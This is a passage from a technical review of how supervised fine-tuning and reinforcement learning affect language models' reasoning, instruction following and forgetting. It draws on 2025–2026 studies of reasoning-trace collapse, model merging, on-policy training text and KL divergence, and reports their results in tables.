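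Qi and colleagues suggest that SFT on long chains of thought makes models more vulnerable to this interference, while RL makes them more robust. Their evidence for SFT comes from maths, and their results for programming suggest the opposite. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model kept.

| Model | Maths | Combining facts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 90.3 | 70.6 | 42.8 |
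| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.8 | 67.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 92.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 58.4 | 77.2 |

MathIF also gives mixed evidence. Adding constraints lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's maths accuracy from 71.4 to 57.6 per cent, but lowered that of s1-32B, which also had only SFT on long solutions, from 62.9 to 61.0 per cent.

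The apparent benefit of RL may also arise because SustainScore checks only whether the answer is right, so a model that ignores the constraints can do well. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained with RL on maths, kept 95.8 per cent of its correct maths answers but scored only 52.8 on IFEval. AceReason-Nemotron-14B is a more convincing example of a benefit from RL, since it kept 92.1 per cent and scored 83.6 on IFEval.

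## How instruction training can weaken reasoning

Models are often trained further after reasoning fine-tuning. A company may download a reasoning model and fine-tune it on its own requests and answers. In this kind of data, the answer usually follows the question directly, without a chain of thought. If the model then does worse at maths, the final score alone doesn't show whether it has stopped reasoning before it answers or still reasons but makes more mistakes.

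### Ceasing to reason and reasoning worse

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used two measures to separate these failures. The first, the valid reasoning rate, is the share of responses with a chain of thought that is complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. The second is accuracy on those responses alone. They fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate chain of thought.

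By the end of training, Qwen3-8B never reasoned validly on chemistry questions, even though its chemistry score had risen. On GSM8K, which it had not trained on, it reasoned validly in 60 per cent of responses and solved 80 per cent of the problems. Its accuracy was 98 per cent when it reasoned validly, which implies an accuracy of about 53 per cent when it did not.

The model seems to reason as well as before but less often. However, the model itself determined which problems it reasoned about, and these may have been easier for it than the rest. The 98 per cent could therefore overstate how well it would do if it reasoned about every problem.

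Training software can represent missing reasoning with either an empty pair of reasoning markers or no markers at all, and this choice made a large difference. On GSM8K, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a valid reasoning rate of 100 per cent with the empty markers but 58 per cent without them. Qwen3-8B did better without them. An empty block is identical in every example, so it should spread easily to other prompts. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty block from the loss, three of the four models kept much more of their reasoning on chemistry questions.

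### Short answers and instruct models

Instruct models have no separate reasoning block, but many write out some working when given a maths problem. SFT on short answers may suppress this too. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 instruct models on five datasets, including GSM8K and medical exam questions, using either SFT or RL that rewarded correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.7 per cent after SFT and 79.7 per cent after RL.

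They also found that SFT could leave the larger models worse than before training, which they attribute to short answers overriding the models' own chain of thought. This is plausible, but comparing scores isn't enough to establish it without also counting how often the models still wrote out their working. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scored much higher with SFT than with RL (49.2 against 32.6 per cent), probably because it had little useful reasoning to lose.

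*Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a study of industrial equipment monitoring, compares training on a teacher model's answers alone with training on its answers and reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2 per cent but slightly improved Ministral-8B's.

### Forcing a model to start reasoning

A more direct test is to make the model reason on every problem. The software can write the marker that opens the reasoning block, or stop the model from closing the block immediately, then let it continue. If accuracy returns to its old level, the model had stopped reasoning but could still do it. This test also prevents the model from reasoning only on easy questions.

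Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, applied this test to four reasoning models. They fine-tuned each model on data without chains of thought, either 6,761 Rust programming problems or 10,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The reasoning rate in the table is the share of responses on the new task that have any text in the reasoning block. The other scores are averages over MATH-500, GPQA and IFBench, none of which the models were trained on.

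| Model and new task | Reasoning rate after training | Other tests, before | Other tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B, Rust | 0.0 | 45.4 | 32.9 |
| OpenThinker 7B, summaries | 0.0 | 46.9 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Rust | 63.5 | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, summaries | 0.8 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Apriel 15B, Rust | 33.1 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Apriel 15B, summaries | 35.2 | 58.4 | 43.4 |
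| Olmo 3 7B, Rust | 100.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, summaries | 100.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |

The average score on the other tests fell every time, but by very different amounts. A model can stop reasoning on the new task and keep reasoning on other tasks. The distilled Qwen model almost never reasoned before writing a summary, yet it still scored 88.2 per cent on MATH-500, down from 93.8.

In five of the six runs that reduced reasoning, the reasoning rate fell below 90 per cent within the first quarter of training. Stopping training just before that point protected the other scores, but the models learned much less of the new task. On average, they scored 7 points lower than fully trained models on Rust and 11 points lower on summaries.

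Feng and colleagues prevented the models from closing the reasoning block for the first 10 tokens to force them to reason. OpenThinker had two quite different results on MATH-500.

| New task | Before training | After training | With forced reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 82.8 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| Summaries | 84.8 | 14.7 | 44.6 |

After the Rust training, forcing the model to start reasoning restored almost all of its accuracy, so it had simply stopped reasoning. After the summary training, forcing it to start recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The model may have been reasoning worse, or it may have closed the reasoning block soon after the tenth token.

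Text in the reasoning block may not be useful reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Replacing its reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed more of its decisions than removing the reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones.

The results for Olmo 3 show how much a model's measured reasoning rate depends on the definition of reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that the model always reasoned, whereas Twist and colleagues saw its valid reasoning rate on GSM8K fall to 45 per cent in one format and 80 per cent in the other. In Twist and colleagues' tests, the model mostly failed by starting a chain of thought without completing it. Feng and colleagues would count an unfinished chain as reasoning because the reasoning block is not empty. The two groups also trained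 the model on different data.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Feng and colleagues repaired most of the damage by averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, a technique called model merging. If θ₁ stands for the original weights and θ₂ for the fine-tuned ones, the merged weights are

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_2 - \theta_1)$$

The merging ratio α sets how much of the change from fine-tuning to keep. Suppose fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.58. With α at 0.75, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.08, or 0.56. The same calculation applies to every weight in the model. An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one.

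The researchers chose the largest α at which the merged model still reasoned on every problem in a small calibration set from the new task. For example, if the model reasoned on 100 per cent of the problems at α = 0.25 and 0.5, 92 per cent at 0.75 and 10 per cent at 1, they would choose 0.5. The search takes little compute because a model that has stopped reasoning closes its reasoning block immediately, so the first 20 or so tokens are enough to tell. Merging added about five minutes and 25 cents to each run.

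The merged models reasoned on 98.6 to 100 per cent of the test problems. Their average on the other tests was 0.6 points higher than the original models' after Rust training and 1.9 points lower after summary training. OpenThinker's MATH-500 score returned to 83.7 and 83.3 per cent. After summary training, merging also recovered the part of the drop that forced reasoning had not. The merged models also beat the originals on the new task in all eight cases, by an average of 5.6 points on Rust and 2.6 on summaries.

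Merging and early stopping both produce a model between the original and the fully trained one, but merging worked better on the new tasks. The distilled Qwen model scored 28.9 per cent on Rust with early stopping and 41.6 per cent with merging. Merging keeps part of the effect of the later updates, which early stopping leaves out.

Merging still lost almost half of the gain from full fine-tuning, which had raised that model's Rust score from 30.6 to 50.1 per cent. The selection rule can also miss other kinds of damage, because it is based only on whether the model reasons. Olmo 3 never stopped reasoning, so the rule gave α = 1, which left the fine-tuned model unchanged. But its IFBench score had fallen from 43.3 to 36.5 after the summary training, so training on one kind of instruction had probably made it worse at following others.

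### Why repeated solutions make reasoning fragile

How a model learned to reason affects how well it still reasons after later training. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training with many passes over a small set of solutions worked better than one pass over a large set, but they tested their models as soon as that training ended. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested models after a further stage of training.

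Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the base model's own correct solutions to maths problems, each for 140 updates of 32 examples. The "drilled" copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" copy trained on 4,480 solutions once each. The third copy used the drilled copy's problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. Comparing it with the other two shows whether any harm comes from repeating the same text or from having few problems.

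The next stage was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers. Two harsher stages used only 20 updates but three times the learning rate, one on some of the same instructions and the other on puzzles with answers but no reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 221 MATH-500 problems, with the reasoning block always opened for the model.

| Model | Before later training | One pass over instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
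|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

All three trained copies were equally good before the later training, but only the drilled one got much worse during it. The copy trained on fresh solutions saw the same few problems, so the harm must come from repeating the same text. The direction of the effect is well supported, because it recurred in two new runs of the whole design, in a larger Qwen model and in a model from another family. Its size is much less certain, since the extra loss in the drilled 9-billion-parameter models during the harsh instruction stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, depending on the run and the set of solutions.

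The gap between the drilled and once-trained models was large only when they were forced to reason. After the harsh instruction stage, none of the models opened a reasoning block when left to answer freely, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled and once-trained models were then only 9.7 points apart. When the block was opened for them, the gap was 35.4 points, and only the drilled model still did badly.

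The drilled model usually failed by stopping too soon. After the bare-answer stage, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model, and 97 per cent of its responses ended inside the reasoning block. When a response was very short or had no boxed answer, Sheikh added "Wait" and let the model continue. This recovered 41 per cent of the drilled model's extra loss after the harsh instruction stage, but only 6.5 per cent after the bare-answer stage.

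Repetition may do harm by making a model overconfident in the choices it already favoured. The drilled model did give a lower probability to the base model's other ways of writing a solution. To test this explanation, Sheikh trained another copy, without repetition, on solutions sampled at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. By Sheikh's measure, this copy moved three-quarters as far from the base model as the drilled one had, and it survived both harsh stages. Overconfidence alone therefore seems insufficient to cause the harm, unless the harm begins somewhere between those two distances.

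### A lost habit or a lost ability

Retraining suggests that the drilled model had kept most of its ability. Sheikh took the version whose accuracy had fallen to 59.3 per cent and trained it on correct solutions to new maths problems. A single update on 32 solutions raised its accuracy to 84.7 per cent. Five updates closed 98 per cent of the gap between it and the once-trained model.

Thirty-two solutions are very unlikely to teach a model to solve a quarter of a set of competition problems. They might still have refreshed some mathematics, so Sheikh also retrained the model on the base model's responses to ordinary chat prompts. These responses had a complete reasoning block before the answer but contained almost no maths. Twenty updates again closed about 98 per cent of the gap. After the bare-answer stage, which had left the drilled model at 22.5 per cent, the same retraining closed 97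 per cent of the gap.

Poor accuracy under forced reasoning does not prove that a model has lost an ability. Opening the reasoning block only makes the model start reasoning. The model also has to keep working until it reaches an answer, and the later training had suppressed that too. This could also explain OpenThinker's partial recovery after summary training, since merging restored its score almost completely. However, merging also reverses some of the weight changes, so it is weaker evidence than retraining on chat responses.

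Recovery with so little training may not be typical. Sheikh used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so training never overwrote the base model's knowledge. The base model could also already solve 94.7 per cent of the test problems. In a separate experiment, Sheikh taught it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could barely do within the token limit. The drilled copy reached 37.9 per cent accuracy, against 66.3 per cent for the once-trained copy. The harsh instruction stage then wiped out the accuracy of every copy. A skill that comes mainly from fine-tuning may be much easier to lose than one the base model already had.

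If a model's reasoning ability is suppressed rather than lost, developers may be able to restore it with a few hundred examples instead of repeating the reasoning training. Someone who uses the model without retraining it can't benefit from the ability in either case.

### Training on both kinds of data

Developers can also combine instruction and reasoning data in one training run. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) made a controlled comparison of such mixtures. One teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered each prompt twice, once directly and once with a chain of thought. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on different proportions of the two kinds of answer.

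Training on direct answers and training on reasoning used the same prompts, so the comparison shows what a model misses when it learns only from direct answers. With 1.3 million general prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 per cent on open-ended maths after training on direct answers and 74.7 per cent after training on reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning scored 55.4 per cent, slightly above the 14-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers.

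When the models trained on direct answers first and reasoning second, a 25 per cent share of reasoning was enough to recover most of the gain on open-ended maths.

When reasoning and direct-answer examples were instead shuffled together, models trained on 25 to 50 per cent reasoning got better at maths than those trained on direct answers alone, but still wrote short responses. Once reasoning exceeded half of the examples, the models switched abruptly to writing a chain of thought every time. The amount of reasoning text can't explain why the switch comes at that point, because if a chain of thought is ten times as long as a direct answer, reasoning already supplies half of the tokens at only 9 per cent of the examples.

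The number of examples probably matters more because the start of a response determines whether it includes reasoning, and each example shows that choice once. If 60 per cent of the examples open with reasoning, a model may learn to give that opening a probability of about 0.6. Software that always picks the most probable token would then produce reasoning every time, but would never do so if only 40 per cent of the examples opened with it. Boizard and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

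Their sequential runs always ended with training on reasoning, so they do not show how much reasoning a model would keep if it trained on direct answers last. A company follows that order when it fine-tunes a finished reasoning model on its own data. In most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested, this order sharply reduced reasoning on the new task.

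## Why imitation can erase earlier abilities

Fine-tuning a reasoning model on short answers can stop it from reasoning, and fine-tuning an instruct model on maths can make it worse at keeping to a word limit. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting. SFT seems to cause more forgetting than RL. This could be because of the SFT objective itself, or because the training text usually wasn't written by the model being trained. Developers could change the source of the text without giving up SFT.

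### Counting losses and gains separately

A model can forget a great deal while its average score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. The table shows two invented training runs, scored on the same 100 questions.

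| Before → after | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 58 | 40 |
| Right → wrong (forgetting) | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong → right (backward transfer) | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong → wrong | 38 | 20 |
| Score before and after | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |

After run B, the model gave wrong answers to a third of the questions it used to get right, but its average score doesn't show this. This matters because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

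On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. If its accuracy is *a* before training and *b* after, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is about

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

The first factor is the estimated share of questions answered correctly by luck before training, and the second is the share answered wrongly afterwards. With four options and an accuracy of 60 per cent both times, luck accounts for apparent forgetting on 5.3 per cent of the questions. Subtracting this leaves 14.7 per cent forgetting in run B and none in run A. The correction covers only guessing. A model whose unreliable working solves a problem half the time will also change its answer between tests without any training, so it helps to test the original model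 more than once.

A wrong answer after training doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that may answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Two models can both be right and still write very different text. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this kind of difference. If π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one, the divergence for a single prompt is

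$$D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where the sum covers every possible response *y*. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and very large if the fine-tuned model has almost stopped writing something that the original often wrote.

Suppose a model has to divide 1 by 2 and only ever writes "0.5" or "1/2", both of which are correct.

| Model | "0.5" | "1/2" | KL divergence from the original |
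|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Slightly changed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Reversed | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Almost always "1/2" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.19 |

The third value is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or 1.11 − 0.28. The order of the two models matters, since swapping them changes the last value from 3.19 to 1.54.

All four models are always right. SFT on solutions from a teacher who always writes "1/2" would still push the model towards the last row. RL that rewards only correctness would give both answers the same reward, so it would not push the model towards either.

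### Text from another author

Text that a model writes during its own training is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. Reasoning fine-tuning is usually off-policy because a person or a teacher model wrote the solutions. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe this mismatch as a reason SFT can damage a model's existing abilities.

SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas RL can only reweight text that the model already produces. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular solution, RL with eight attempts per problem will almost never sample it, but SFT on that solution would raise its probability directly.

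Suppose the model in the example instead writes "0.5" 40 per cent of the time, "1/2" 10 per cent and a wrong answer 50 per cent. If it learns only from its own correct answers, it will move towards 80 per cent "0.5" and 20 per cent "1/2", which keeps the old ratio between them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that this is the closest always-correct model to the original, as measured by the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. That divergence is 0.69 here, compared with 2.30 for a model that always writes "1/2". The paper also proves that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest solution, under simplifying conditions that real networks don't fully meet.

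### SFT and RL on the same problems

The slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises comes from Chu and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on the card game described earlier and on a navigation task set in real places, then tested them with changed rules or images. The RL models still performed well after the changes, but the SFT models did poorly. However, RL worked well only after some SFT had taught the models to answer in a consistent format.

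Jin and colleagues later followed the card game through both SFT and RL. They concluded that RL mostly restored reasoning that had got worse during SFT and added little that was fundamentally new. When a model seems to generalise because of RL, part of its score may therefore come from abilities it already had at an earlier SFT checkpoint.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of RL and SFT on realistic problems. Among more than 20 open reasoning models, those trained with RL consistently carried their gains over to other tasks better than those trained with SFT. Because these models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same maths problems. They used correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with or without its thinking mode for SFT, and rewarded correct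 answers for RL.

| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
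| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the thinking solutions improved maths performance almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it lowered the IFEval score for instruction following by 27 points. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index, which divides the average relative change on one group of tests by the average relative change in maths and multiplies by 100. For the last four tests in the table, the index is −41 for SFT with thinking, −250 for SFT without thinking and +29 for RL. The model trained without thinking has a worse index than the one trained with thinking only because it gained so little in maths. Its average loss on the four tests was smaller (45 per cent against 65). Almost nine-tenths of the RL model's gain on these tests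 comes from CoQA, where the base model had scored only 10.

Some of the losses also look like failures to answer properly. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgement, so a score of 2.3 is far below what guessing would give. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on long solutions by the same teacher, its HaluEval score rose from 54.7 to 72.6 in the first pass. The drop in instruction following is better supported, because Ren and colleagues also saw one after a single pass, although it disappeared with longer training.

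### Changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. They reduced the activity in each layer to its two main directions of variation, averaged the results over the layers, and measured how far the average moved.

| Prompts | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 19.2 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| Other reasoning | 6.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
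| Other tasks | 38.2 | 113.7 | 36.9 |

RL shifted the model least in every group. On the other tasks, however, it shifted the model almost as far as SFT with thinking did, although the RL model improved on those tasks and the SFT model got much worse. SFT without thinking shifted the model three times as far as SFT with thinking but lowered its scores less. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the forgetting well.

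The changes in the models' output fit this explanation better. KL divergence from the base model was much larger after SFT than after RL, on reasoning problems and on other tasks. Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write text and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. On maths problems, few tokens changed rank by much after RL, and most of those were connecting words such as "but" and "so". After SFT, many more tokens changed rank, including some with no clear connection to the task.

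### SFT on text from an RL-trained model

These comparisons change both the training objective and the source of the text. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) separated the two in the jigsaw study mentioned earlier, now titled *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to put them back in order. The model solved none of the puzzles before training, but it could still start learning through RL because the reward gave partial credit for each correctly placed piece.

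The experiment compared RL with three forms of SFT, each using a different kind of text: bare answers, reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answer, and correct responses collected during the RL run. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its last four columns show results for finding a described object, reading documents, answering general questions about images, and solving college-level problems.

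| Training | Steps | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 62.8 | 51.3 |
| RL | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 64.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT, bare answers | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 59.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT, responses from the RL run | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 60.4 | 48.8 |

All four methods taught the puzzles about equally well, as far as a test of only 100 images can show. The methods in the last two rows have the same training objective, and both use text that includes reasoning. Changing who wrote the text reduced the drop in RefCOCO score from 37.5 points to 8.6, which is strong evidence that the origin of the text matters.

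The zero on MMStar is probably due to answer format, since guessing would score well above zero on a multiple-choice test. Zhang and colleagues found the most forgetting on tasks whose answers look like the lists of numbers used as puzzle answers.

SFT on the RL responses still caused more forgetting than RL itself. But the RL run used a learning rate ten times smaller and penalized KL divergence from the original model, so the training objective may not explain the remaining difference. This method also saves no compute the first time, because the long RL run has to finish before the responses exist.

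### On-policy text or negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and with RL on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. They compared SFT and RL models that did equally well on the new task. RL hardly changed the average score on six tests of earlier abilities, including IFEval, whereas SFT lowered it substantially. The difference was largest when the new task was maths. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain these results.

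Two differences between RL and SFT could explain this. RL trains on the model's own answers, and it makes bad answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of having or lacking these two features on the chemistry questions.

| | Learns from good answers only | Also pushes bad answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
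| Another author's answers | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

GRPO, the RL method that most of these studies use, scores several attempts at a problem and compares each with the group's average. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled during training. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, so negative examples seem to matter little. Shenfeld and colleagues say this contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed RL's advantage to negative examples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite another paper that favors on-policy data, *Retaining by Doing* by Chen and colleagues (2025).

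To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing. They then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any digit of the correct parity as an answer, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of change in the network's weights.

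In a small network, SFT on the correct labels calculated to keep the network closest to its starting point caused even less forgetting than RL. Imitation therefore did not inherently cause more forgetting than RL in this network.

The evidence from language models is weaker. KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in these models, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why changing a model's behaviour on one task should harm its performance on others. Their proof about RL also concerns the divergence from the new model to the old, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the old model to the new. In the small network, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well (93 and 96 per cent).

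### Starting models and amounts of data

Forgetting looks milder in finished models than in many of these experiments. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after training, using 12 public benchmarks that they split into nearly 100 parts. After correcting for guessing, they call forgetting low if it affects under 10 per cent of questions, moderate up to 20 per cent and high above that.

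| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, instruction tuning | Low to moderate | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Base model, reasoning training | Mostly low, but moderate for general knowledge and high for culture | Large in maths and logic |
| Instruct model, reasoning training on little data | Low | Low |
| Instruct model, reasoning training on much data | Mixed | Mixed |

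Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for instruct models trained on a lot of reasoning data. They grouped SFT and RL together because the two showed similar patterns. That seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, but the finished models came from different developers, who could have mixed in other data to protect old abilities. Base models also saw worked examples before each question, while trained models did not, so some of the gains and losses may come from the prompt.

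The benchmarks that show low forgetting after training on little data mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a model can do well on them and still lose instruction-following ability. s1-32B, for example, became much worse at following instructions after training on very little data.

### Comparisons in which SFT does as well or better

Ren and colleagues object that earlier studies often stopped SFT during the early dip in scores. They compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same problems, batch size, length limit and number of updates for both. They tried two versions of GRPO, one that always rewarded the correct format and one that rewarded it only when the answer was right.

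| Test | Base | SFT | GRPO, format reward if correct | GRPO, format reward always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| GPQA | 44.1 | 63.3 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 72.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| TruthfulQA (helpfulness) | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 99.1 |

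SFT scored highest on all five reasoning tests, including the three outside maths. Results on the general tests were mixed, and changing the format reward affected the IFEval score more than switching between SFT and the better version of GRPO.

Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general. They did not match total compute between SFT and RL, and their SFT used solutions from a stronger model. Their RL also seems to have fallen far short of what was possible, since Huan and colleagues' RL raised the same base model to 55.7 per cent on the AIME. Huan and colleagues probably stopped SFT too early. Each group may have compared a well-developed version of one method with a weak version of the other.

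In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou and colleagues looked for the cause in the SFT data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did less well. However, SFT worked better with solutions from the RL-trained model than with those from the stronger Qwen3-14B. A mixture with 70 per cent of its solutions from the RL-trained model did best.

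Part of that difference is probably due to format again. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2 per cent, the RL model 45.7, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions only 1.1, which is well below the score expected from guessing.

The amount of training data also mattered. GRPO trained on eight attempts per problem, while SFT trained on only one. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed the remaining gap. SFT did better than RL when 90 per cent of the mixture came from the RL-trained model. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare solution methods. They repeated the matched comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base.

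| Training | Average on other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|
| RL | 42.5 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | 42.1 |
| SFT, half from each model | 42.6 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 39.7 |

The first three scores are practically the same, so this repeat supports a tie between SFT and RL more than a win for SFT. The best SFT data also came largely from a model that had already been trained with RL. Hou and colleagues show that SFT can pass on what RL has found, which is a weaker result than showing that SFT can replace RL.

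Neither reply settles the question of forgetting, because SFT could generalise as well as RL and still erase more of a model's earlier abilities. Both groups started from base models and mainly measured new abilities, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues started from an instruct model, which had more abilities to lose.

### What comes from the objective and what from the text

Most of the difference in forgetting seems to come from the source of the training text. In the jigsaw study, SFT on responses from an RL run avoided most of the damage, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Off-policy training caused more forgetting even when it also made bad answers less likely.

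The objective still matters, because it determines which text the model learns from. RL collects new answers as the model changes, while an ordinary SFT dataset stays fixed. With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same reward, so problems that are far too easy or too hard have no effect. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this focus on medium difficulty explains RL's advantage in models that handle images. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised better when they left out problems the model had never solved during RL.

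On-policy text isn't a complete safeguard. Sheikh's drilled models became fragile even though they trained only on their base model's own solutions. On-policy text also limits what a model can learn, because a small model may never produce the solutions that a stronger teacher could provide. On-policy distillation tries to avoid that limit by adding a teacher.

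## Training methods that preserve both abilities

Much of the forgetting comes from training on text the model did not write, so one remedy is to change that text. Developers can also mix in instruction data, average the old and new weights, change how much each token counts in the loss, or train instruction following directly. Most of these methods have helped in at least one experiment, but researchers have rarely measured both reasoning and instruction following in the same model, and some of the plain SFT runs used for comparison were weak.

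### Solutions in the model's own words

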